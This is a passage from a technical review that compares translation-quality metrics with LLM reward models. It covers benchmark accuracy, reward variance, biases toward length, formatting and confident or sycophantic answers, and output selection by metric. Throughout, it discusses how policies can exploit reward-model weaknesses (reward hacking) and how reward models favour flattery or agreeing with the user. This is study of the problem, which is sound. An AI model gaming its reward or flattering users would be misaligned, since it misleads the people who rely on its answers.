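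Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the model wrote 16 responses, and each reward model marked the response it scored highest as preferred and another as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusted each copy to make the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, without generating new text during training. The trained models were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and, together with three unmodified Llama models, received 12,190 votes.

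The best of the nine trained models scored 1216 on Arena and the worst scored 1172, so the best would win about 56% of votes between the two. The original model scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement over it. The table compares Arena scores with the RewardBench scores that *Think Twice* gives for five of the reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Accuracy on right and wrong answers (PPE) | Arena score after training |
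|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56% | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 61% | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 61% | 1172 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 63% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 60% | 1204 |

The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score was the only one of the five that clearly helped. Across all nine, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena scores. They had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range and chance could have strongly affected the correlation, as it did when WMT compared only the top four translation systems.

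The best predictor of a trained model's performance was the reward model's accuracy on the human preference pairs, with a correlation of up to 0.77. How well the reward model ranked the 20 chatbots barely predicted it. Rankings average over many responses, so they can be accurate even when a reward model often misjudges individual pairs. Athene-RM-70B, whose trained model came first, agreed with the voters on only 66.6% of pairs, yet its ranking of the chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with theirs. The experiment supports what the history of text-quality metrics had suggested, that segment-level agreement matters more for training than agreement on rankings.

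Frick and colleagues also asked whether a reward model's weakest categories matter more than its average. For nearly every measure, the correlation with Arena scores rose as they gave more weight to the lowest-scoring categories, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, so the advantage of worst-case scores over average scores is uncertain. Frick and colleagues say only that worst-case scores may predict better. InternLM2-7B-Reward also doesn't fit their explanation well. It scored the correct program higher in only 44% of coding pairs, worse than guessing, but the model trained with it ranked third of the nine. DPO also gives a policy little opportunity to find weaknesses in the reward model, because the responses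 are fixed before training starts, so the explanation would fit reinforcement learning better.

### Equal accuracy, different results

Human votes are too expensive for testing many reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost by letting reward models stand in for people. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each in turn served as the "golden" standard of quality while the other nine acted as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

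share of improvement = golden-score gain from optimising the proxy / golden-score gain from optimising the golden model

If optimising the golden model directly raises the golden score by 2 points and optimising the proxy raises it by 1.5, the proxy's share of the gain is 0.75. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench prompts was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

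Wen and colleagues then asked how much accuracy should reveal if regressional Goodhart were the only problem and both quality and error were normally distributed. They solved the equations numerically, but the answer also has a simple form:

real share of the apparent gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain in score is real, as in the earlier best-of-100 example. At 90% accuracy, 90% of the gain is real, and at 65%, only 21% is. If this model were right, a developer would need to know only the accuracy.

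The experiments didn't fit the formula. With one golden model, quality hardly fell as best-of-n selection grew stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, though their accuracy was similar. Wen and colleagues conclude that other forms of Goodhart's law also affected the results. Flipping labels at random is also a mild way to create errors. Real reward models can share systematic faults, so they may depart further from the formula.

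### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy also misses what they call reward variance, which is how far apart a reward model's scores are for the responses the policy is likely to write. A policy has little to learn from when all its usual responses get nearly the same score, even if the scores rank them correctly.

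Suppose a policy gives a good, middling or poor answer to a prompt, each a third of the time. These answers have true quality 1, 0.5 and 0, so the average quality is 0.5. One training update changes each answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward-model score and the average score. The table shows the result for three reward models.

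| Reward model | Scores (good, middling, poor) | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Rise in average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| B | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.107 | 0.024 |

A and B are equally accurate, but the policy improves 20 times as fast with A as with B. It improves about ten times as fast with C as with B, even though C prefers the poor answer to the middling one. All three rank the good answer first, so they are equally good for best-of-n selection whenever that answer is among the candidates. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

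Multiplying B's scores by 20 would fix the problem on this prompt, but it would also magnify the updates on prompts where B's scores are already far apart. Some training algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, divide the scores for each prompt by their spread. That would solve B's problem here, but it would also amplify random errors in closely spaced scores. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory hold for GRPO too.

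*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the rewards given to the policy's responses, raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. It also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual responses but similar scores to another's. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

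To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used the scores of a strong existing reward model as the measure of true quality. They built five reward models from different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

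| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence of a general pattern. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the rise in quality,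 at 0.94.

High variance makes a policy follow the reward model quickly, whether or not the reward model is right. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it did not raise true quality the most because it was inaccurate. In the first experiment, with longer training, true quality leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models than under the true scores, and sometimes fell. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure because it treats every disagreement with true quality as harmful, even though different errors affect training differently.

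### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

The Pythia results also suggest that reward models lose some accuracy on unfamiliar text. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was right on 76.2% of pairs from that dataset but on only 58.7% of pairs that the policy had written. Some of this drop occurs because two responses from one model tend to be closer in quality than two from different models, which makes them harder to rank. Even the reward model trained on the policy's own responses reached only 66.0% on them. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain about 7 of the 17.5 points, the difference between 66.0% and 58.7%.

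That comparison used the policy before reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why the reward model should become less accurate during training. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly must make some errors, and fitting it to the starting policy's responses keeps the errors small on those responses. As the policy changes, it writes more responses on which the fit is poor. Collecting more preference data from the starting policy doesn't solve this, because the reward model is still fitted to that policy's responses rather than to those written later in training.

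According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that smaller reward models were less robust than larger ones, and that reward models were less robust at higher rewards, which a policy reaches as it trains.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows that a decline isn't inevitable. In its experiment, a judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and that probability was the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. An answer key showed which of the model's 25,600 answers were correct. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, with no sign that the model had found answers the judge overrated. But the run was short, the model was small, and the questions had definite answers. A reward model for essays or advice has no answer key, and its errors may be easier to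 exploit.

Even this reliable reward had a limited effect on the policy. In 57% of the training groups, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong, so a perfect judge would have given them all the same score.

Wen and colleagues tested whether benchmarks predict better when they use responses from the policy that developers plan to train. Accuracy on these responses predicted PPO results slightly better than accuracy on the original RewardBench responses (0.65 against 0.61), but it predicted best-of-n results worse (0.64 against 0.75). However, their ten reward models all started from the same model and differed only in their labels, so the experiment could hardly detect the kind of mismatch that Malik and colleagues found.

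### Ties, calibration and grouping by prompt

Researchers in the two fields treat ties differently when they test scores. WMT gives metrics credit for correctly predicted ties. Most reward-model benchmarks contain no ties, and Frick and colleagues dropped tie votes when they computed accuracy. An exception is the Ties domain in RewardBench 2, where one prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among right answers. If it gives "red" 3 points, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5, the order is acceptable, but training would push the policy harder towards "red" than away from "brown".

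Calibration, the match between score gaps and how often people prefer the higher-scoring response, gets little attention in either field. Gehrmann argues that reward-model benchmarks should check it, because training methods such as DPO depend on differences between scores. Wen and colleagues found almost no relationship between a standard measure of calibration error and the performance of the resulting policies, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is not very surprising, because doubling every score ruins calibration but leaves best-of-n choices unchanged, and in PPO it has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

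Both fields now compare outputs for the same input. RewardBench 2's accuracy measures segment-level agreement, because the four responses it compares all answer one prompt, though Gehrmann likens it to a system-level test. WMT has around 20 translations of each source text, while a reward-model benchmark usually has two to four responses per prompt. Wen and colleagues found that five responses per prompt predicted trained policies slightly better than two. When they held the number of human comparisons constant, the extra responses improved prediction for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

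## Tests with planted errors and irrelevant features

Benchmark accuracy shows how often a reward model is wrong, but not why. To find out, researchers change one property of a text, keep the rest the same, and see how the score changes. The score should fall if they plant an error and hardly change if they add something irrelevant, such as bullet points. Researchers who study metrics have mostly planted errors, while those who study reward models have mostly added irrelevant features.

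### Damaged texts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran such tests on metrics built on pretrained language models. For translation and summarisation, they took source texts with at least two human translations or summaries, treated one as a system's output and used the rest as references. They scored that output, damaged it and scored it again. A metric failed if the damaged outputs scored no lower on average than the originals, or if heavier damage didn't lower the score more than lighter damage.

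The metrics passed most of the tests, but several failed a simple one that cut off the end of a summary. BERTScore's F1 didn't fall, even though the cut removed information and could leave a broken sentence. Its recall fell but its precision rose, probably because different summaries of an article overlap more at the beginning than at the end. ROUGE and some versions of BARTScore also failed. Every metric passed the same test on WMT's single-sentence translations, so whether a metric detects an error can depend on the kind of text.

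Other faults came from the language model inside the metric. MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, represents each text by the vector of its last token. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, ten random tokens at the start of each text lowered the score by 1.3%, while ten at the end lowered it by 99.4%. UniEval scores a summary by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about it. When He and colleagues replaced every summary with the same line of praise, which contained no summary, the overall UniEval score rose from 0.864 to 0.905, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126.

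Small errors of meaning are harder to detect, because nearly all the words are still right. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, compared meaningless translations with fluent ones that distort only the sentiment of the source. They concluded that all three metrics needed tuning to detect sentiment errors.

### Empty outputs and wrong languages

Zouhar and colleagues tested COMET-22 on outputs that no reader would accept. The table shows its average scores for translation from English into Russian or Ukrainian.

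| Text scored as the translation | Russian required | Ukrainian required |
|---|---|---|
| Real translation in the right language | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Real translation in the other of the two languages | 0.797 | 0.807 |
| Real translation in Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 |
| Nothing | 0.316 | 0.329 |

Answering in Russian instead of Ukrainian lowered the COMET-22 score by only 0.025 points. In the 2025 WMT competition, a COMET-22 gap of 0.017 between two systems corresponded to an 80% chance that human judges would rate them significantly differently. Using the wrong language therefore lowered the score about as much as a modest difference in quality would.

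CometKiwi receives neither a reference nor the name of the required language, so it cannot detect output in the wrong language. It also scored empty outputs too high, at 0.537 on average for German to English, although the rating guidelines call for 0. In eight of 550 cases, a real system's translation scored lower than an empty one. COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations.

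These errors also occur in practice. In 2025, several systems produced Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic. When Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics detect catastrophic translations in that language pair, COMET-22 reached an F1 of 79%, compared with 98% for a second human rater. The source-only control, which had no access to the translations, reached 76%, probably by flagging nearly everything.

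### Challenge sets and sentinel metrics

An ordinary program can detect an empty output or a wrong language, but fluent text with the wrong content is a harder problem. WMT invites researchers to submit challenge sets, which are collections of translations designed to expose weaknesses in metrics. There were four in 2025:

- CoDrift has 3,326 examples, including translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Quality estimators often give them high scores. Its creators name CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy, the metric that Tan and Monz trained with the reward-model loss.
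- GAMBIT+ has 289,443 examples about occupations. The source doesn't specify the worker's gender, but the target language has grammatical gender. A masculine and a feminine translation can then be equally faithful, yet metrics showed a systematic bias.
- SSA-MTE has 12,769 examples in 11 African languages, on which metrics agreed poorly with people.
- MSLC25 has 369 examples of low-quality translation, on which scores were unstable.

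CoDrift suggests that a metric can respond to how a translation reads without measuring what it means. Sentinel metrics measure how closely a metric can agree with people this way. Perrella and colleagues introduced them in 2024, and WMT's recent competitions include them as controls. Each uses only the source, only the reference or only the output. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) argues that they should rank low. If one ranks high, the test may be too easy or reward spurious correlations.

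In 2025, the output-only sentinel beat CometKiwi at the system level with a score of 0.572. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics, the sentinel's score rose to 0.684, the largest gain of any metric. The tuned systems had apparently acquired surface qualities that earn high scores from networks trained on ratings, but were not as good as those scores suggested.

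Some of this agreement is legitimate, because weak systems often write clumsy text. But COMET-22 scored only 0.770 in the same comparison, so much of a metric's agreement with people could come from fluency alone.

### Length and formatting in reward models

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models prefer a correct answer when the wrong one looks better. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong answer. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the nearly 40 models tested.

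| Model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Eurus RM 7B | 87.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 42 points when the elaborate style moved from the right answer to the wrong one. In mathematics, it picked the right answer only 28.4% of the time when the wrong one was more elaborate. SOLAR instead preferred plain text. Liu and colleagues also examined policies trained with four reward models. When a reward model was less affected by style in chat, the test results of the policy trained with it also depended less on style, though four is a very small sample.

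*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on the same altered texts. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote those versions to remove the added feature, so both texts in each pair were machine rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

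The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs overall, and in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Conflict was lowest for structure, at about 15%, because people also liked the structured version.

### Confidence and agreement with the user

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of these biases have changed direction. It tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. On school mathematics problems, each model scored a wrong answer against a correct one of similar length, then against a correct one padded from about 170 words to 477. Padding made an older model more accurate but several newer ones less accurate. The developers of the newer models had curated the training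 data to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

All five models penalised uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer lower with a hedge than without one, though the hedge should have raised its score.

The last test measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which has also appeared in a released chatbot. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the model agreed with the suggestion.

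| Reward model | User suggests the right answer | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | almost 100% | 58% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 60% | 63% |

An ideal reward model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes closest to simple deference, since it nearly always follows right suggestions and usually follows wrong ones. DeBERTa's two figures are almost equal, and it often stopped ranking an answer first even when the user endorsed it. Much of its failure therefore seems to be instability when the prompt changes.

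LLM judges have similar problems. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) planted biases in a controlled way and found that they affected even recent large models.

### Are the two lists really different?

On this evidence, metrics miss small errors of meaning and reward models overrate surface features. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because researchers tested the two differently. They tested metrics by planting errors, which can reveal only that a score fails to fall when it should. They tested reward models by adding irrelevant features, which can reveal only that a score changes when it shouldn't.

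Metrics and reward models show similar faults when they are tested in similar ways. In one of RM-Bench's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the false statement scored 4.66. Metrics also reward a surface feature, fluency, when they give high scores to fluent text that departs from the source.

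Both metrics and reward models can also favour particular models' writing. In tests by He and colleagues, versions of BARTScore built on the language models BART and T5 each favoured summaries from systems built on the same model. Fein and colleagues found that rewards rose or fell with how typical a response was of a given language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

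Reward models have more opportunity than translation metrics to learn mistaken preferences about length and format, because a chatbot's answer can be almost any length and in any format. A source text largely determines how long its translation should be, which makes padding easy to recognise.

### Models or raters?

A reward model's bias may simply be its raters' bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train their reward models. When only one of two responses was structured, it was labelled as the preferred one 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. But in the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the model relied on them in a way that people didn't.

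The training formula can produce some of this exaggeration. Suppose a reward model knows nothing about two responses except that one is structured. To match the 65.5% in its training data, the Bradley–Terry formula requires a bonus for structure of:

ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points

If two test responses differ only in structure, this bonus makes the reward model score the structured response higher 100% of the time. The bonus for jargon is only 0.18 points, but the response with jargon also scores higher every time. A slight tendency among raters becomes a fixed rule in the reward model, and a policy in training can gain the bonus on every prompt. The share of pairs won therefore measures how consistent a bias is, not how large. A bonus of 0.18 points would rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality.

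A bonus for length or structure is not always a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, since a detailed answer can be more helpful. Structured answers in the training data may also have had better content.

Raters can't be responsible for all of these errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time, while LLM judges preferred them in 75 to 85% of pairs. Newer reward models probably penalize long answers because of the data their developers chose. COMET scores empty outputs too high because of a gap in its training data; a rater who followed the guidelines would have given them 0.

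COMET can also learn which scores are usual for a language pair, even if every rating in its training data is correct. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest quarter of the English-to-German ratings from the training data, COMET's average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

### Faults that nobody thought to test

A planted-error test finds only the faults its designers thought of. According to He and colleagues, their tests aren't exhaustive, and a metric that passes them all may still have blind spots. BLEU passed all their translation tests, yet newer metrics agree better with human judgments.

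More benchmarks don't necessarily help, because they tend to test the same features. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026) covers seven biases, including length, formatting and confidence. In its new tests, a language model improves the wrong answer's presentation and worsens the right answer's, so a failure can't be traced to a single change.

A test for bias in only one direction can also miss bias in the other. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected real votes in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted of two responses. This avoids artificial rewriting, but a reward model that always preferred short, plain text would get a perfect score, so the test would miss the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

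Automatic searches for a metric's faults could make tests less dependent on researchers' guesses. He et al. built a small example of such a search, which looks for texts that BERTScore misjudges, and *BiasScope* (2026) works towards detecting biases in LLM judges automatically. Optimising a system's outputs for a high score is also a search, and it needs no list of suspected faults. Researchers used it to find that COMET overlooks errors in numbers and names.

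## Using a metric to choose among candidate outputs

A translation system gives every possible translation of a sentence a probability and normally outputs one of the most probable. It finds that translation by beam search, which builds several translations word by word and keeps only the likeliest. But the likeliest translation is often not the best. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that had come "mit Ansage". The paper's system output the literal "with announcement" and gave a far lower probability to a human translator's "predictably".

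Another way to choose an output is to have the system generate many candidates at random, according to its own probabilities, and use a metric to pick one. Several research groups have asked people to rate the chosen outputs and found effects ranging from clear improvement to clear harm.

### Two ways to choose

Suppose a system translates "Der Zug fährt um 15 Uhr ab" and produces three candidates:

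- A: The train leaves at 3 pm
- B: The train departs at 3 pm
- C: The train departs at 5 pm

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding treats each candidate as a stand-in reference for the others. Suppose candidates A, B and C have six words each, and the metric is the share of words that two candidates have in common. A and B share five words, B and C share five, and A and C share four. B has the highest average similarity to the other two, at 0.83 compared with 0.75 for both A and C, so the system outputs B. The rationale is that a good system's samples cluster around the right meaning, so the most typical candidate is probably sound.

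If the metric ignores numbers and compares only the other five words, B and C look identical and tie at 0.90, with A at 0.80. The wrong time is then as likely to be chosen as the right one. Two of the three candidates have the right time, but that doesn't help when the metric ignores numbers.

Quality-estimation reranking is simpler because it is best-of-n selection with a quality estimator. It scores each candidate independently, so if A, B and C scored 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86, the system would output C. Reranking also takes much less computation. For 1,000 candidates it needs 1,000 scores, while MBR decoding needs a million if every candidate also serves as a reference.

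### The case for choosing by BLEURT

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate translations per sentence and chose among them using MBR decoding with several metrics. Professional translators then marked errors in the chosen translations. The table shows the results for English to German, and its last column gives the average number of MQM penalty points per segment.

| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT, older version | BLEURT, newer version | Penalty points |
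|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 34.7 | 23.4 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| Chosen by chrF | 34.2 | 25.8 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| Chosen by older BLEURT | 29.2 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| Chosen by newer BLEURT | 25.4 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 37.1 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Choosing translations with either version of BLEURT reduced the penalty by about a fifth, although BLEU scores fell by as much as nine points. The translators found fewer omissions and fewer terms that were wrong for the context. Choosing with BLEU or chrF mostly produced translations close to the beam search output, because common wording is most likely to match other candidates. Choosing with BLEURT could produce less common wording, which scored lower on BLEU.

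The improvement was real, but the same table shows that BLEURT's scores exaggerated it. Each BLEURT version gave its highest score to the translations selected with that version. Both versions also scored all the BLEURT-selected translations above the human translation, which had only about a quarter of their penalty points.

The gain also depended on the system that produced the candidates. When Freitag and colleagues used a translation model a quarter of the size, choosing by BLEURT still raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. A weak system's samples are poor substitutes for references, and they include more of the odd texts that a metric scores unreliably.

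### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the method to look for faults in COMET. They reasoned that if a metric is insensitive to a kind of error, the candidates chosen with it should contain more errors of that kind. They generated 100 candidates per sentence between German and English, chose among them with different metrics and read the results. The translations chosen with COMET often had wrong numbers or misspelled names, even when most of the candidates had them right. One gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band.

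To measure this, they used a program to find numbers that differed between source and translation, then checked each case by hand to exclude harmless differences such as "15:00" for "3 pm". The share of numbers that were wrong was 4.4% in translations chosen using BLEU and 4.6% using chrF++, a variant of chrF. It was 7.2% using a COMET model trained on direct assessments and 16.6% using a newer one trained on experts' MQM scores, so better training ratings evidently didn't fix the problem.

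COMET had done better in a 2021 WMT test with planted errors, where it mostly preferred a correct translation to one with swapped numbers. But candidates in a real pool differ in many ways at once, so the choice depends on how heavily the metric penalises one error compared with another. Amrhein and Sennrich altered human translations and measured how far their average COMET similarity to the 100 candidates fell. Altering a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, a person's name by 0.068, and an ordinary noun by 0.232. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore score higher than one whose only error is a misspelled noun. The order was the same when they used human references instead of the candidates, so the candidates' poor quality was not the main cause.

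They then tried to repair the model trained on direct assessments by adding about 61,000 examples with altered numbers or names, and lower scores, to its 640,000 original training examples. The table shows how well the numbers in English-to-German translations matched those in the source, measured by F1.

| Translation | Match between numbers (F1, %) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.7 |
| Chosen by chrF++ | 93.4 |
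| Chosen by BLEU | 91.4 |
| Chosen by retrained COMET | 90.2 |
| Chosen by original COMET | 89.1 |

Retraining closed only a small part of the gap. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-R, the pretrained network inside COMET, represents different numbers so similarly that further training can't easily separate them. The retrained model's system-level correlation with human judgments on WMT's 2020 data differed from the original's by no more than 0.006 on average, so a standard agreement study would not have revealed either the fault or the partial repair.

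Metrics can also miss errors that are much more common than wrong numbers. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports that, in a set of social media translations, 29% of the samples scored high on XCOMET but low with human annotators. Errors of cultural understanding were especially common in these samples, often because the translation was too literal. For text like this, choosing the translation with the highest XCOMET score could favour the ones readers like least.

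### Higher scores, worse translations

Reranking has a worse record with human raters than MBR decoding. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) compared the two on four test sets, using COMET for MBR decoding and COMET-QE, a version that needs no reference, for reranking. Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5.

| Test set | COMET, beam search | COMET, reranked | Human rating, beam search | Human rating, reranked | Human rating, MBR |
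|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 0.580 | 0.601 | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.27 |
| English to Russian, news | 0.536 | 0.621 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.66 |
| English to German, talks | 0.303 | 0.407 | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| English to French, talks | 0.481 | 0.555 | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 |

Reranking raised the COMET score on every test set, but the annotators never rated the reranked translations higher. Scores on BLEURT, a metric from another research team, also rose on all four sets, so checking with it would also have suggested an improvement. In a second study of the Russian news translations, experts counted 80 critical errors after reranking, against 49 for beam search and 40 for MBR decoding. Fernandes and colleagues got better results by combining several estimators with the system's own probability.

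Freitag and colleagues had found the same difference between reranking and MBR decoding. Human raters gave 4.05 and 3.44 to the translations that two versions of COMET-QE picked from 1,000 candidates, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. Some of the reranked translations had nothing to do with the source. MBR decoding partly protects against such outliers because a candidate unlike the others gets a low average similarity. Best-of-n selection with a reward model lacks this protection.

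MBR decoding doesn't always help either. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested MBR decoding and reranking with a single metric, each choosing among 128 candidate translations from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. It compared the chosen translations with the model's greedy output, which takes the most probable token at each step. The chosen translations scored higher on other neural metrics, but with either method, human raters generally found them no better, and sometimes worse. This may differ from the BLEURT result because Gemini's ordinary output was already good, which left less room for real improvement.

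### When more candidates help

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found large gains from reranking in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They had five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, generate up to 1,024 candidates and used the metric CometKiwi to choose among them. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments per model from 0 to 100. The smallest model's average rose from 45.7 with a single candidate to 62.2 with 1,024, and the largest model's rose from 69.4 to 74.6. The sample is small, but ratings rose for all five models.

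Choosing by metric worked badly for English-to-Icelandic translation because most of the models wrote poor Icelandic. For one sentence about prison oversight, a single candidate was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30, while the winner among 1,024 candidates was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. CometKiwi can't detect when a translation is in the wrong language, which is apparently why fluent Chinese with roughly the right meaning scored highest.

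Tan and colleagues evaluated the results with metrics other than CometKiwi, including COMET-22, XCOMET, MetricX and ReMedy. All of these had access to an Icelandic reference, and their scores rose as the number of candidates grew. Only scores on the overlap metrics fell, and they did so for every model except the largest.

Overlap metrics can't generally settle such disagreements, because a lower score may reflect either worse translations or just unusual wording. BLEU fell by nine points for translations chosen with BLEURT, which translators preferred, and by six for English-to-German news translations chosen with COMET-QE, which annotators slightly disliked. In the Japanese experiment, small models with 1,024 candidates scored lower on BLEU and chrF++ than larger models with one candidate, but the annotators disagreed with that ranking.

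### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) named the underlying problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It arises when developers evaluate a system with a metric that helped to build it, or with a related one. They call the interference direct when developers use the metric to choose outputs, and indirect when the metric influences the system's training.

They measured direct interference using 20 candidate translations per sentence from Tower-v2, a language model for translation with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for English to Chinese.

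| Output | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 |
| Chosen by chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 |
| Chosen by COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 |

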